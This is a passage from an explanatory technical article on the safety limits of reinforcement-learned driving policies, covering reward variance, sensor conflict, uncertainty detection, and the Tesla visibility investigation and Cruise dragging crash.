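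A policy learning to overtake might receive a return of 1 for completing the manoeuvre and −1 for giving up. A cautious version completes 80 per cent of its attempts and averages 0.6. A bold version completes 90 per cent and averages 0.8, but causes one extra accident in a million attempts. If the penalty for an accident is 1,000, the extra accidents lower the bold version's average return by only 0.001, so training favours it. The cautious version has the higher return only if the penalty exceeds 200,000. For accidents to matter, the penalty r must be at least about 1/p, where p is the probability of an accident, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues require r to be much larger.

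A penalty of that size makes the return extremely noisy. The variance is the average squared return minus the square of the average return. Accidents alone contribute pr² to the average squared return, and the average return cannot be further from zero than pr + (1 − p), so

$$\operatorname{Var}[R]\;\ge\;pr^2-\bigl(pr+(1-p)\bigr)^2\;\approx\;pr^2$$

With r = 1/p, the variance is about 1/p. If p is one in a million, the variance is about a million and the standard deviation about 1,000, even though the returns of accident-free drives differ by at most 2. The average over n drives has a typical error of 1,000/√n. Reducing that error to 0.1, half the difference between the bold and the cautious policy, takes 100 million drives, or 10 billion if the penalty is ten times as large.

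A smaller sample can easily mislead. A million drives have a 37 per cent chance of containing no accident, and in that case the bold policy looks better. The usual remedy for noisy returns is to subtract a baseline, such as the critic's estimate of the expected return. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this does not solve the problem, because the baseline is just as hard to estimate. They conclude that hard safety constraints belong outside the learned part of the system.

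The calculation assumes that hazards are as rare in training as on the road and that only an actual accident changes the reward much. Developers can relax the first assumption by staging a hazard thousands of times in a simulator, and the second by using a reward that penalises close approaches as well as collisions, as Waymo's did in *Imitation Is Not Enough*. But they have to think of the hazard first. If the simulator never generates a particular sensor fault, then p is zero in training, and pr is zero however large the penalty.

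### Training does not determine the response to new inputs

Many different settings of the network's weights can earn a high return on the training inputs, and they may disagree about every other input. A model with a single weight shows how this applies to sensor conflict. Let x be the distance to an obstacle according to the camera and y the distance according to the lidar, and suppose the policy brakes according to the mixture

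$$d = w\,x+(1-w)\,y$$

Suppose a policy estimates distance as a weighted average of a camera reading and a lidar reading. If the two sensors agreed throughout training, the estimate was the same whatever the weights, so every choice of weights produced the same driving and the same return. If the camera later gives 20 metres and the lidar gives 60, the estimate depends on the weights, which the training return did not constrain.

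| Weight w | Distance on which the policy acts |
|---|---|
| 1 (camera only) | 20 m |
| 0.5 (average) | 40 m |
| 0 (lidar only) | 60 m |
| 2 | −20 m |

Training did not favour any row over another, so the result depends on the random starting value of w and the order of the updates. If the training data had small measurement errors, training would favour a weight that averages them out, with more weight on the more precise sensor. This works well when both sensors are working but badly when the more precise one has failed. A real network has far more weights, and engineers cannot tell which row describes it just by inspecting them.

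Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, measured how policies trained by reinforcement learning respond to noisy lidar. The policies drove in a simulator that recreated scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of recorded traffic. Each policy received 120 simulated lidar values with a range of 50 metres, 12 values for the edges of the drivable area, the car's state and the next ten points on its route. The policies were trained on 5,000 scenes with algorithms designed to raise the reward while limiting a separate safety cost. Each time step in a collision added 2 to that cost, as did each time step off the road.

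The researchers then added Gaussian noise, meaning random errors that follow a bell curve, to the lidar values and ran the policies through 500 scenes at each noise level. With the constrained policy optimisation algorithm, the average cost per scene rose from about 2 to more than 10, even at relatively low noise. A variant of the algorithm stayed below 3 at every level tested. It had one additional input, a second network's prediction of how soon the car would next collide or leave the road.

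Without noise, the two versions had performed similarly. Over 1,000 scenes, the plain version had a higher average cost than the variant (2.00 against 1.52) but reached its destination more often (in 88 per cent of scenes against 82). A developer who chose by success rate on clean data would have picked the policy that broke down in noise. The second network worked from the same observation as the policy and supplied no independent measurement of the road, so the difference lay in how the two versions processed the same readings.

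The experiment is a mild test of sensor faults. Gaussian errors go in both directions, so they partly cancel out across neighbouring lidar beams, whereas a cloud of steam can produce many false returns that together look like a wall. Keswani and Bhattacharyya acknowledge that they tested only Gaussian noise. Their policies also had no camera or radar data that could conflict with the lidar.

The same researchers tested policies on a different data set from the one they were trained on, without retraining. They compared five algorithms, each with and without the additional input. Of these ten methods, the one with the lowest cost on the Waymo scenes (1.15) had the highest cost when transferred to nuPlan, another collection of recorded drives (9.70). But constrained policy optimisation had a lower cost on nuPlan after training on Waymo scenes (2.13) than after training on nuPlan itself (3.26).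 Policies can therefore work on unfamiliar data, but their scores on familiar data did not indicate which ones would.

A small change in how the car responds can greatly affect a trained policy. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen of the University of Tartu trained policies on a map of their city and tested them in CARLA, where steering and acceleration follow more complex dynamics. Early versions steered too much or too little and made no meaningful progress. The policies began to work in CARLA only after the team varied each training vehicle's steering and acceleration response by up to 10 per cent in either direction. Later versions still sometimes stopped in the middle of a tight turn even though they had room to complete it. The team suspects that the training map lacked such turns.

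### The policy may depend on the wrong cue

Causal confusion occurs when a network bases its action on something that accompanied the right action in training but was not the reason for it. Suppose a network learns by imitation from video that includes the dashboard, where a lamp lights up whenever the human driver brakes. The network can match the recordings very well by braking when the lamp is on. When the network drives, the lamp lights up only after the car brakes, so the network does not brake.

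Reinforcement learning corrects this mistake because the policy acts on the cue during training and crashes. However, trial and error cannot separate two cues that always occur together. If lidar measures distance directly and the camera does not, a network may learn to drive well from the lidar before it has learned much from the images. The remaining errors then provide little training signal for improving its use of the camera. The policy therefore depends on the lidar despite having both sensors, and its driving in clear weather would not reveal this.

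Correct behaviour can also make it hard to tell which cue a policy is using. Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA and found that their policy stopped at stop signs only when another vehicle was approaching. They then built 63 scenarios in which two vehicles would collide unless one gave way, with a stop line in front of one of them. No collisions occurred, but the vehicle on the main road gave way in 59 per cent of cases. When the team removed the stop lines from the policy's input, its behaviour changed in one of the 63 scenarios.

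The reward did not penalise crossing a stop line, so training did little to make the policy use the line, and this is not strictly causal confusion. But a passenger who saw the car wait for crossing traffic could easily conclude that it had recognised the stop line. A test that removes only one input can correct that impression.

### One observation can stand for two road states

If a parked truck blocks the sensors' view, the policy gives the same command whether or not a pedestrian is about to step out. Training then favours the action with the better average return. If a collision is penalised 100 times as heavily as slowing down, the braking threshold from the previous section is 1/101, so slowing gives the better average return only if a pedestrian steps out in more than about 1 per cent of passes. Driving past the truck at full speed may therefore be the optimal behaviour under the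 reward used in training.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, built a scene in CARLA in which a large truck stands at the roadside and a pedestrian walks out from in front of it into the car's path. The policy received 36 lidar distances, each the nearest return in a 10-degree sector, along with the car's speed and the distance and direction to its goal. Every half second it chose one of nine actions, each combining braking, holding speed or accelerating with moving left, moving right or keeping its lane. The reward was −10 for a collision and 5 for reaching the goal, with small terms for speed and steering.

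A standard reinforcement-learning method collided when it first encountered the pedestrian. Its reward then levelled off and fluctuated, and collisions still occurred after extended training. SAGE-RL, the method Hu and colleagues propose, gives control to an expert policy when its estimate of risk passes a threshold, and then learns from the expert's actions. Compared with the standard method, SAGE-RL's reward rose more steadily, and its time to collision was longer late in training.

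Rarity cannot explain the late collisions, because the standard method had been trained on many encounters with the pedestrian by then. The inputs may be part of the reason. At 20 metres, a 10-degree sector is about 3.5 metres wide. If the truck and the pedestrian are in the same sector, the input includes only the distance to the truck, which is nearer. A single scan also does not show whether a person is standing still or walking. Slowing down for the parked truck, whether or not anybody was visible, would still have been a safe response. In SAGE-RL, an expert trained from human demonstrations and corrections could show the policy such responses. The comparison therefore indicates that training with reward alone worked poorly in this scene, but it does not show how often such a policy would hit a pedestrian in general.

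In the same paper, Hu and colleagues tested policies on 100 recorded Waymo scenes, each in a normal version and one where they altered the other vehicles' movements to make dangerous events, such as sudden cut-ins, more likely. A standard reinforcement-learning policy collided in 21.2 per cent of the normal versions and 43.8 per cent of the altered ones. SAGE-RL collided in 8.8 and 13.2 per cent. All of these rates are far too high for a public road, so the increase is more informative than the rates themselves.

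### A wrong action leads to less familiar situations

A driving policy's output affects its next input. If a false lidar return makes a car brake and swerve in a bend, the car may come to rest diagonally across the lane with its front cameras facing a barrier. The policy's response to the first unfamiliar input has then produced a second one that it must also handle.

A policy that issues ten commands a second takes 6,000 steps in a ten-minute drive. Suppose it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of making a mistake at each step. If it recovers from each mistake immediately, the average drive contains 0.06 wrong steps. If one mistake makes every later step wrong, the average is about 180, because a mistake then affects half the drive on average. Real policies fall between these extremes, depending on how well they recover.

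Reinforcement learning is good at teaching a policy to recover from its own mistakes because the policy experiences their results in training, but this helps only with mistakes that occur in training. Sisask and colleagues found that their policy became stuck in 17 per cent of CARLA scenarios. In one typical case, the policy's car pulled out to pass a vehicle while another was approaching. The car and the approaching vehicle both braked, and neither then moved out of the way. The same policy had controlled every moving vehicle in training, and the researchers concluded that it relied too heavily on others' cooperation.

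### Whether imitation and written rules share these faults

Imitation learning shares most of these problems. A network trained on recordings extrapolates just as freely, is trained on few rare events and cannot detect what is behind a truck. It is also more prone to causal confusion and accumulating errors than a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Adding a reward to imitation learning reduced failures in Waymo's hardest scenarios, so removing the reward would not obviously make a policy safer.

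Written rules fail differently from trained policies. An engineer can write a rule for an event that has never happened, without needing 100 million drives. Anyone can also read the rule beforehand and work out what it will do with a given input, although this becomes difficult when thousands of rules interact. But hidden road users are a problem for rules too, and a rule still applies when the engineer's assumptions are false, as in Tempe.

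Hu and colleagues also compared these approaches on a small robot with a lidar that moved indoors at about half a metre per second. The table gives the number of successful runs out of 20.

| Method | Narrow gap | Barrier across the route | Obstacle crossing | Obstacle cutting in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed planner | 20 | 20 | 8 | 10 |
| Imitation from recordings | 14 | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Imitation with human corrections | 20 | 17 | 16 | 17 |
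| Standard reinforcement learning | 13 | 12 | 11 | 11 |

The hand-designed planner succeeded in every run with stationary obstacles but in less than half of its runs with moving ones. Reinforcement learning was mediocre throughout. With 20 runs per cell, a difference such as 8 successes against 11 could easily be chance, but the planner's drop is too large to be chance. SAGE-RL, which combines reward with expert takeovers, succeeded in all 80 of its runs.

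*SPACeR* (2025), which proposes a way to keep reward-trained policies close to human driving, warns that policies that maximise reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. In a mildly unusual situation, an imitation-trained car tends to do something a person might do, which other drivers can anticipate. Training by reward alone creates no such tendency. The objection is a good reason not to blame reinforcement learning for a crash without evidence, but it does not show that a reward-trained policy is any safer. A fair comparison would train all three kinds of system for the same roads and then test them with the same sensor faults.

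### GigaFlow

The strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can produce policies that cope with unfamiliar conditions comes from an Apple paper, *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025). It describes a policy trained in a simulator called GigaFlow without any recordings of human driving. The policy learned through self-play, which means it interacted with copies of itself. One network controlled every car, cyclist and pedestrian, up to 150 in each simulated world. In under ten days, on one computer with eight graphics processors, the policy drove 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of continuous driving.

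Several features of the training exposed the policy to a wider range of situations. The simulator randomly stretched, sheared and mirrored its eight maps. Each road user had its own randomly chosen reward weights, so some drove cautiously, others were likely to run red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic. The policy received its own weights as an input but not those of the others, so it had to handle drivers whose habits it could not observe. Training also discarded up to 80 per cent of the samples, those in which the action had turned out about as well as the critic predicted. This concentrated the updates on less routine moments, which directly counters the weak training signal from rare events.

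The finished policy then drove in three test environments it had not trained in: CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, a simulator based on Waymo's recordings. It outperformed the best earlier system in each, including systems designed or trained for that test. In Waymax it had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined every collision and judged five to be avoidable and the policy's fault. In most of the others, a simulated vehicle swerved into the car or the scenario began with a collision already under way. In nuPlan they attributed none of the 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios to the policy. The developers made these judgements of fault themselves, though they published videos of the reported infractions.

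The paper's best-known figure, an average of 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents, comes from GigaFlow's own simulator. For that test, the team reduced the random disturbances to the vehicles' motion and set every road user to prioritise safety. The figure therefore describes traffic in which every road user follows the same careful policy. The results in the three outside environments are better evidence of how the policy handles unfamiliar conditions.

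GigaFlow included some uncertainty about the road. The simulator added noise to the policy's reading of its own vehicle's state and to the vehicles' movements, hid other road users' goals and accelerations, and gave the policy only a partial view of its surroundings. The developers call this noise modelling "minimalistic". Waymax and nuPlan then added errors from real recordings, including hidden objects, wrong or missing traffic-light states, and obstacles that appeared at the last moment. The policy handled these errors well, which is evidence that it can tolerate imperfect perception.

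The policy received a single description of the scene, with the position, size and speed of each nearby road user, rather than readings from its own cameras, lidar or radar. Its training therefore included no case in which two sensors contradicted each other, or in which one froze while the others kept working. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues state that they worked entirely in simulation and largely left out perception, which developers would have to model much more closely for a working vehicle.

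Researchers have since disagreed about how far the result extends. Sisask and colleagues tried a similar approach, aiming to drive in Tartu. Their two policies scored 29 and 30 out of 100 on CARLA's main set of test routes, while GigaFlow scored 93. This does not refute the original result, because their networks were a tenth of the size and trained on 57 and 630 years of driving. Sisask and colleagues note that their policies assume perfect detection of other road users, and that a version for real streets must train with hidden objects and detection errors.

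Variety in training may matter more than length. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained policies by self-play for 100 billion steps, about a tenth of GigaFlow's total. A policy trained with a simple reward almost never caused a collision among copies of itself, but it was less reliable in traffic that followed a standard car-following formula, and more training did not close the gap. The paper credits GigaFlow's randomised reward weights with overcoming this problem. *TerraZero* (2026) also accepts that GigaFlow's policies are robust to changed conditions, but criticises their training for using only synthetic maps and road users with identical vehicle dynamics.

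By the same reasoning, a policy that must handle sensor conflict needs varied sensor conflicts in its training, and these take much more computation to simulate than a list of objects. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) partly addresses this by extending self-play to simulated camera images. As in *OPTED*, the camera policy learns by copying a teacher that does not need images. This teacher receives the object list and follows GigaFlow's design. The camera policy reached a given driving score in roughly 3,000 times fewer steps than one trained from images by reward. Copying makes camera training practical, but the teacher does not use the images, so it cannot demonstrate how to drive more cautiously when glare makes them unreliable.

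## Recognising untrustworthy input and falling back

A driving policy can slow down for glare only if some part of the system detects that the camera has become unreliable. An estimate can be doubtful because of the road, gaps in the training or a faulty sensor, and the right response depends on the cause.

Aleatoric uncertainty about the road remains even when every sensor works and the network has had ample training, as when a parked truck hides a pedestrian. The car can reduce it by slowing down until it has a better view. Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little training. A network that has never encountered an overturned trailer can misjudge one even when the sensors show it clearly, and engineers can correct that by training the network on more examples. In a sensor fault, the reading itself is wrong, but a frozen camera's sharp picture of an empty road contains nothing that would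 raise either kind of uncertainty.

### Ensembles and reconstruction error

An ensemble is a group of networks that engineers train for the same task from different random starting values. Every network receives the same input. Their answers tend to agree where the training data settled the matter and to spread out where it did not. If network m gives a probability pₘ that a pedestrian is about to step out, and p̄ is the average over all M networks, the total uncertainty splits into two parts:

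$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m}p_m(1-p_m)}_{\text{road}}+\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m}(p_m-\bar p)^2}_{\text{too little training}}$$

Suppose five networks each give a 20 per cent chance that a pedestrian is behind the truck. The total variance is 0.16, and all of it comes from the situation on the road. If a strange object leads four networks to answer 0 per cent and the fifth to answer 100 per cent, the average is still 20 per cent and the total variance is still 0.16, but all of it now comes from disagreement between the networks. A system that passed on only the average would treat the two situations alike.

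Five networks need about five times the computation of one. Monte Carlo dropout instead runs a single network several times, with different parts switched off at random, and measures how much the answers vary. In *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?*, Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues (2025) rate it among the simplest effective methods, but call it inefficient because it needs several passes for each image. With either method, agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right, because networks trained on the same data can share a mistake, and all of them may agree about a frozen image.

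Engineers traditionally catch faulty readings by comparing duplicate sensors. In the Georgia Tech study *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025) instead compare readings with what a network has learned to expect. They do not rely on duplicate sensors because the same conditions would affect both.

One of these methods uses reconstruction error. A network compresses each reading into a short code and then rebuilds the reading from the code. Because it has practised only on normal readings, it rebuilds those well and corrupted ones badly. The error is the average difference between the N values of the original reading, x, and the rebuilt one, x̂:

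$$M(x)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|x^{(i)}-\hat x^{(i)}\right|$$

Zollicoffer and colleagues rejected a reading when its reconstruction error was five standard deviations from the average for normal driving. If normal errors followed a bell curve, a sound reading would exceed that limit about once in 3.5 million, or once in 97 hours at ten readings a second. But errors need not follow a bell curve, and with other distributions as many as one sound reading in 26 could exceed the limit, causing a false alarm every 2.6 seconds on average. A developer therefore has to measure the false-alarm rate on real drives. Reconstruction error also rises for a real scene that is new to the network, and it can stay low for the frozen picture of an empty road.

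### Surprise in a learned world model

A world model is a network that predicts how the surroundings will change, given what has happened so far and what the car does. DreamerV3, the reinforcement-learning system that Zollicoffer and colleagues mainly used, first learns a world model and then trains a policy on drives that the model simulates.

At each step the model holds a summary of the past, hₜ. From this summary alone it predicts the present state, zₜ, as a set of probabilities, p. When the new reading xₜ arrives, the model infers the state again with the reading included, which gives a second set of probabilities, q. Surprise is the divergence between the two, a measure of how far the reading moved the model from its prediction:

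$$S_t=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q(z_t\mid h_t,x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t\mid h_t)\bigr)=\sum_{z}q(z\mid h_t,x_t)\,\ln\frac{q(z\mid h_t,x_t)}{p(z\mid h_t)}$$

For each possible state, the formula takes the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the predicted one, then averages these logarithms, weighted by the new probabilities. If the reading doesn't change the probabilities, the surprise is zero.

This simplified example uses two named states, whereas a real model's state consists of many unnamed values. Suppose the model predicts a clear lane with 99 per cent probability and an obstacle with 1 per cent. A lidar reading raises the probability of an obstacle to 90 per cent. The surprise is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.01) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.99), or about 3.8. A camera reading that raises the probability of an obstacle only from 1 to 2 per cent has a surprise of about 0.004.

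In the simulated environments that Zollicoffer and colleagues tested, average surprise rose as they added stronger noise to the readings. DreamerV3 already computes the divergence that measures this surprise during training, so using it on the road requires no separate fault detector or examples of the fault.

### Choosing sensors by surprise

A missing sensor is itself surprising to a model that has always had it. Zollicoffer and colleagues therefore trained with sensor dropout, which blanks out a random selection of the inputs during training. The world model learned to infer a usable state from whichever inputs remained. At run time the procedure has four steps:

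1. The world model predicts the present state from its summary of the past.
2. The software combines all the sensor readings and calculates the surprise.
3. If the surprise is abnormally high, the software looks for the subset of sensors that gives the least surprise.
4. The policy chooses its action from the state inferred with that subset.

Step 3 selects the subset

$$x_t^{*}=\arg\min_{x_t^{(i)}}\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q(z_t\mid h_t,x_t^{(i)})\,\|\,p(z_t\mid h_t)\bigr)$$

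where each x⁽ⁱ⁾ is the combined reading from one possible subset. Seven sensors form 127 subsets, and each additional sensor roughly doubles the number. The team used a faster search whose cost grows in proportion to n log n for n sensors. Its results usually stayed close to those of an exhaustive search.

They tested the method in CARLA on three tasks: a stop sign, a right turn and driving on a four-lane road. Between zero and five sensors failed at once, in one of four ways. Gaussian noise added random errors to each pixel, glare whitened the whole frame, jitter shifted the brightness or contrast, and latency repeated old frames. These combinations made 72 settings, and each result came from 15,000 driving steps. The software had no information about which sensors had failed or how.

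| Policy | Preparation for faults | Reward as more sensors failed |
|---|---|---|
| Base | None | Fell most steeply, often to around zero or below |
| Augmented | Training with Gaussian noise | Steadier under moderate Gaussian noise, but fell as failures increased |
| Random Masked Encoder | Training with missing sensors, no selection at run time | Varied less than the base policy, but remained sensitive to glare and latency |
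| Surprise-based selection | Training with missing sensors, selection at run time | Stayed highest, with mild losses |

The Random Masked Encoder is the most informative comparison because it also trains with missing inputs but cannot choose which ones to ignore while driving. Surprise-based selection had a particularly clear advantage under glare and jitter. Under Gaussian noise, it roughly matched the augmented policy, which had trained on that kind of fault. Every method lost some reward under latency, where each frame is sharp and plausible but slightly out of date.

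The CARLA results measure reward, which combines collisions with other losses such as slow progress, so a higher score does not necessarily mean fewer crashes. At least one sensor also stayed reliable in every experiment, which would not be the case if a dust storm obscured the cameras and the lidar together. Four of the seven inputs were overhead views of the road drawn by the simulator, which no real car has, and one of them contained all the available information about the scene. When one of these views stayed reliable, the policy had better information than any working camera could have supplied, so the method's success in finding it may not carry over to real sensors.

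### Whether low surprise means a reading is true

Surprise, like any comparison between readings and a prediction, cannot distinguish a faulty sensor from a working one that detects a child running into the road. In the example with two named states, choosing the subset with the least surprise selects the camera in both cases, so the car keeps driving either way.

The rule also leaves out the severity of a possible mistake, which can justify braking even when an obstacle is improbable. Minimising surprise favours whatever fits the earlier prediction. If that prediction was a clear road, the rule still favours a clear road when a sensor provides the first evidence of an obstacle.

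Tracking surprise over several steps can help to distinguish a real obstacle from noise. Once a real obstacle has entered the model's summary of the past, the next prediction includes it and surprise falls, whereas random noise changes at every step and keeps surprise high. Zollicoffer and colleagues likewise treat consistently high surprise, with nothing in the environment to explain it, as a possible sign of noise. But this works only if the suspect reading enters the summary. If the software rejects the lidar at one step, the summary still describes a clear road at the next, and the same child causes high surprise again. Steam can also produce a steady false return that the model learns to predict, so surprise falls even though there is no obstacle.

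Despite these objections, the results in CARLA still hold, because the faults there were severe and the rejected images contained little useful information. A good world model should also give a pedestrian more than a 1 per cent chance of appearing near a crossing, which would reduce the surprise. To test the dangerous case, a simulator could send a child into the road where only one working sensor can detect her, while the faulty sensors continue to show an empty lane, and count the collisions. Until somebody runs that test, a car should slow down when surprise is high, and should not discard the surprising sensor on that evidence alone. The method already lets engineers specify sensors that the selection must always keep, which would help.

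Zollicoffer and colleagues also developed a version for a vehicle with a single sensor. If the reconstruction error exceeds the limit, the software ignores the reading and the policy acts on the world model's prediction until an acceptable reading arrives and the model realigns its state. In CARLA's four-lane task, this version scored higher than the unmodified system, a standard image filter and a world model designed to suppress noise. Raising the share of corrupted frames generally hurt performance more than corrupting each frame more severely, as expected, because the car can use the model's prediction to get through one bad frame.

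The policy can drive on predicted frames only briefly, because the prediction drifts away from the real road and doesn't include a pedestrian who stepped out after the last good frame. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 28 metres in two seconds of driving on prediction. Zollicoffer and colleagues suggest that the policy could use this time for a cautious manoeuvre, such as pulling over. They also tried the rejection method on Cosmos, a large video-generation model, and it raised the average quality score on corrupt input from 0.755 to 0.810. The video in that test showed a robot pouring, so the result is only weak evidence about driving.

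### Telling the policy that its perception is poor

A system can keep a doubtful reading and give the policy a warning as an additional input. Grabowsky and colleagues tested whether a policy trained by reinforcement learning uses such a warning.

Their simulated car drove along a straight road in CARLA and controlled only its accelerator and brake. It received an overhead picture of the road, reduced to 4 by 25 grey values, and six numbers, including its speed and its distance from the lane centre. The researchers made this input unreliable by deleting the nearest vehicle ahead, the one behind, both vehicles ahead, or all of them from the picture. The deleted vehicles remained on the road, and the car could still hit them.

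The reward was the car's progress towards its destination, with progress early in the drive counting for more. Without that time pressure, the policy could have waited until the traffic had gone, and its perception would not have mattered. A collision, a late start or running out of time brought a penalty.

One policy trained with the deletions but without any warning, and it learned to drive defensively. Another received four additional numbers that identified the current deletion exactly. It adapted to each situation and generally finished faster while still allowing for the risk.

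The difference makes sense because a car that cannot change lanes has much more reason to hold back when the picture may omit the vehicle ahead than when it omits only the vehicle behind. Without the warning, an empty lane in the picture could mean either situation, so the policy has to be careful in both.

Grabowsky and colleagues made the warning in this experiment always correct because they wanted to find out how much a perfect estimate would help. A real detector makes mistakes, and a policy trained with a perfect warning has learned to treat the sensor input as complete whenever there is no warning. Suppose glare affects the camera 10 per cent of the time and the detector catches nine cases in ten. Then glare is still present in about 1.1 per cent of the moments without a warning, and the policy drives through them with full confidence. The policy trained without a warning would at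 least have been cautious throughout. Developers can reduce this danger by training with the detector's actual errors, but they first have to measure those errors in the conditions that matter.

### The investigation of Tesla's degradation detection

A US investigation concerns a detector of this kind in about 3.2 million Teslas. Tesla introduced the software when it began to drop radar in mid-2021, to recognise when camera visibility was too poor. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, relies on the driver, so the software has to warn the driver in time.

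The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, in October 2024 after four reported crashes. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) defined the alleged problem broadly, as a failure of engineering controls to react appropriately to poor visibility. By March 2026 the agency had narrowed it to an alleged failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately.

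NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed that stage, lists nine crashes that killed one person and injured another. In the crashes the agency had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in similar surroundings. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA believes there may be more, because gaps in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search for crashes with the system engaged.

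The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024 and began work on an update to the detector the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. In April 2025 Tesla also claimed that a breakthrough called direct photon counting eliminates the camera's loss of performance in glare. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the detector update or which cars had it.

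On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2,410,002. In the opening document, the agency extended its concern to the detector "both as originally deployed and later updated" and added six recent incidents for analysis.

The agency followed this on 2 July with 24 detailed requests to Tesla, in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Several of them go directly to the questions that decide whether a degradation detector works:

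- For two versions of the detector, which Tesla calls Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, NHTSA asked how many training and test examples contained fog, glare or airborne dust. It also asked for the thresholds and the counts of correct detections, misses and false alarms.
- It asked for the time from the moment an obscuring condition comes into view to its detection, to the alert and to the handover to the driver, along with any braking or steering in between.
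- It asked Tesla to explain a change in 2024 that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.
- It asked what Tesla had changed to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes had increased the number of missed hazards.

NHTSA also asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to the design changes and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. The title seems to conflict with Tesla's case for driving by cameras alone, but it does not show what the document found or whether Tesla's engineers accepted it.

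Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on "Radar Saves Us", photon counting, the individual crashes and false braking. The answers about the failsafe's training data and the alert's colour were still due on 12 August. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still described the analysis as a current investigation.

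NHTSA has not yet concluded that the cars have a defect, and its documents do not attribute the crashes to reinforcement learning or any other training method. They are good evidence that a degradation detector that has been on the road for years can still miss conditions as ordinary as sun glare. The alert's timing matters as much as its accuracy. At 110 km/h a car travels about 31 metres a second, so a correct warning one second before impact is almost useless to a driver who has to look up, understand the scene and brake.

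### What the vehicle can do instead

Once a system recognises that its input is unreliable, it needs an action that is safe given the information it still has. Each common fallback manoeuvre depends on some of the perception that may have failed.

| Manoeuvre | What the vehicle still has to detect | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down and continue | The lane and objects within a shorter distance | Hitting something beyond the range it assumed |
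| Stop in the lane | The path immediately ahead | A collision from behind, or a blocked road |
| Pull over | The kerb, the next lane and anyone close to the car | Moving sideways or forwards with unreliable sensors |
| Hand over to a driver | Whether the driver is attentive | Too little time for the driver to react |

Slowing down works when degradation has shortened the distance at which the car can detect an obstacle without eliminating it altogether. For a detection distance d, a delay τ before braking and a deceleration a, the car can stop for a stationary obstacle if its speed v satisfies

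$$v\tau+\frac{v^2}{2a}\le d$$

With a delay of half a second and braking at 5 metres per second squared, a car that can detect an obstacle at 100 metres can travel at up to about 105 km/h and still stop in time. If fog cuts the detection distance to 30 metres, the limit falls to 54 km/h. The calculation requires the detection distance in the current fog, and an overestimate would let the car drive too fast to stop in time. It also doesn't cover a pedestrian who steps out 10 metres ahead.

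A full stop prevents the car from driving into something unseen but endangers the traffic behind. Stopping may be the best choice in a quiet street, but in the fast lane of a motorway in fog it could cause a pile-up. Designers often prefer pulling over because it is better for other road users, but it requires the car to keep moving when its estimate of its surroundings is least reliable.

### The Cruise crash

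On the night of 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but ran over her before stopping. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles that November and explained the second movement in its recall report to NHTSA. The car's collision detection subsystem had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to leave the traffic lane when it should have stayed where it was. Exponent, an engineering firm that reviewed the crash for Cruise's lawyers, found that the woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on the left side of the car from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected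 the legs but never classified or tracked them as part of a person.

The car therefore had a sensor reading that should have kept it still, but nothing connected that reading to the decision to move. Neither Cruise's report nor Exponent's review attributes the crash to reinforcement learning, and a hand-written rule to pull over after a side impact is enough to produce the same sequence.

The rule to clear the lane after a collision had a sensible purpose. City officials had already complained about driverless cars that stopped in the road and got in the way of fire crews, and moving is usually right after a scrape with another car. But if staying put for a minute does little harm and moving could crush somebody, the car should move only when it has good evidence that nobody is underneath or beside it. A collision is also strong evidence that the car's earlier picture of the road was wrong,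 so there was less reason than usual to rely on the software's judgement of what it had hit.

Cruise changed the software so that the car would stay stationary after more kinds of collision, and said that the new version would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. It estimated that, without the change, a similar failure with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a developer is unlikely to see the failure in road tests before a large fleet is carrying passengers.

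## What the reward function values and what it leaves out

Cruise's engineers specified what the car should do after a collision. In reinforcement learning, developers instead specify how many points each result is worth, and the policy's response to a collision or a doubtful sensor reading depends on those numbers. Most driving rewards are weighted sums such as

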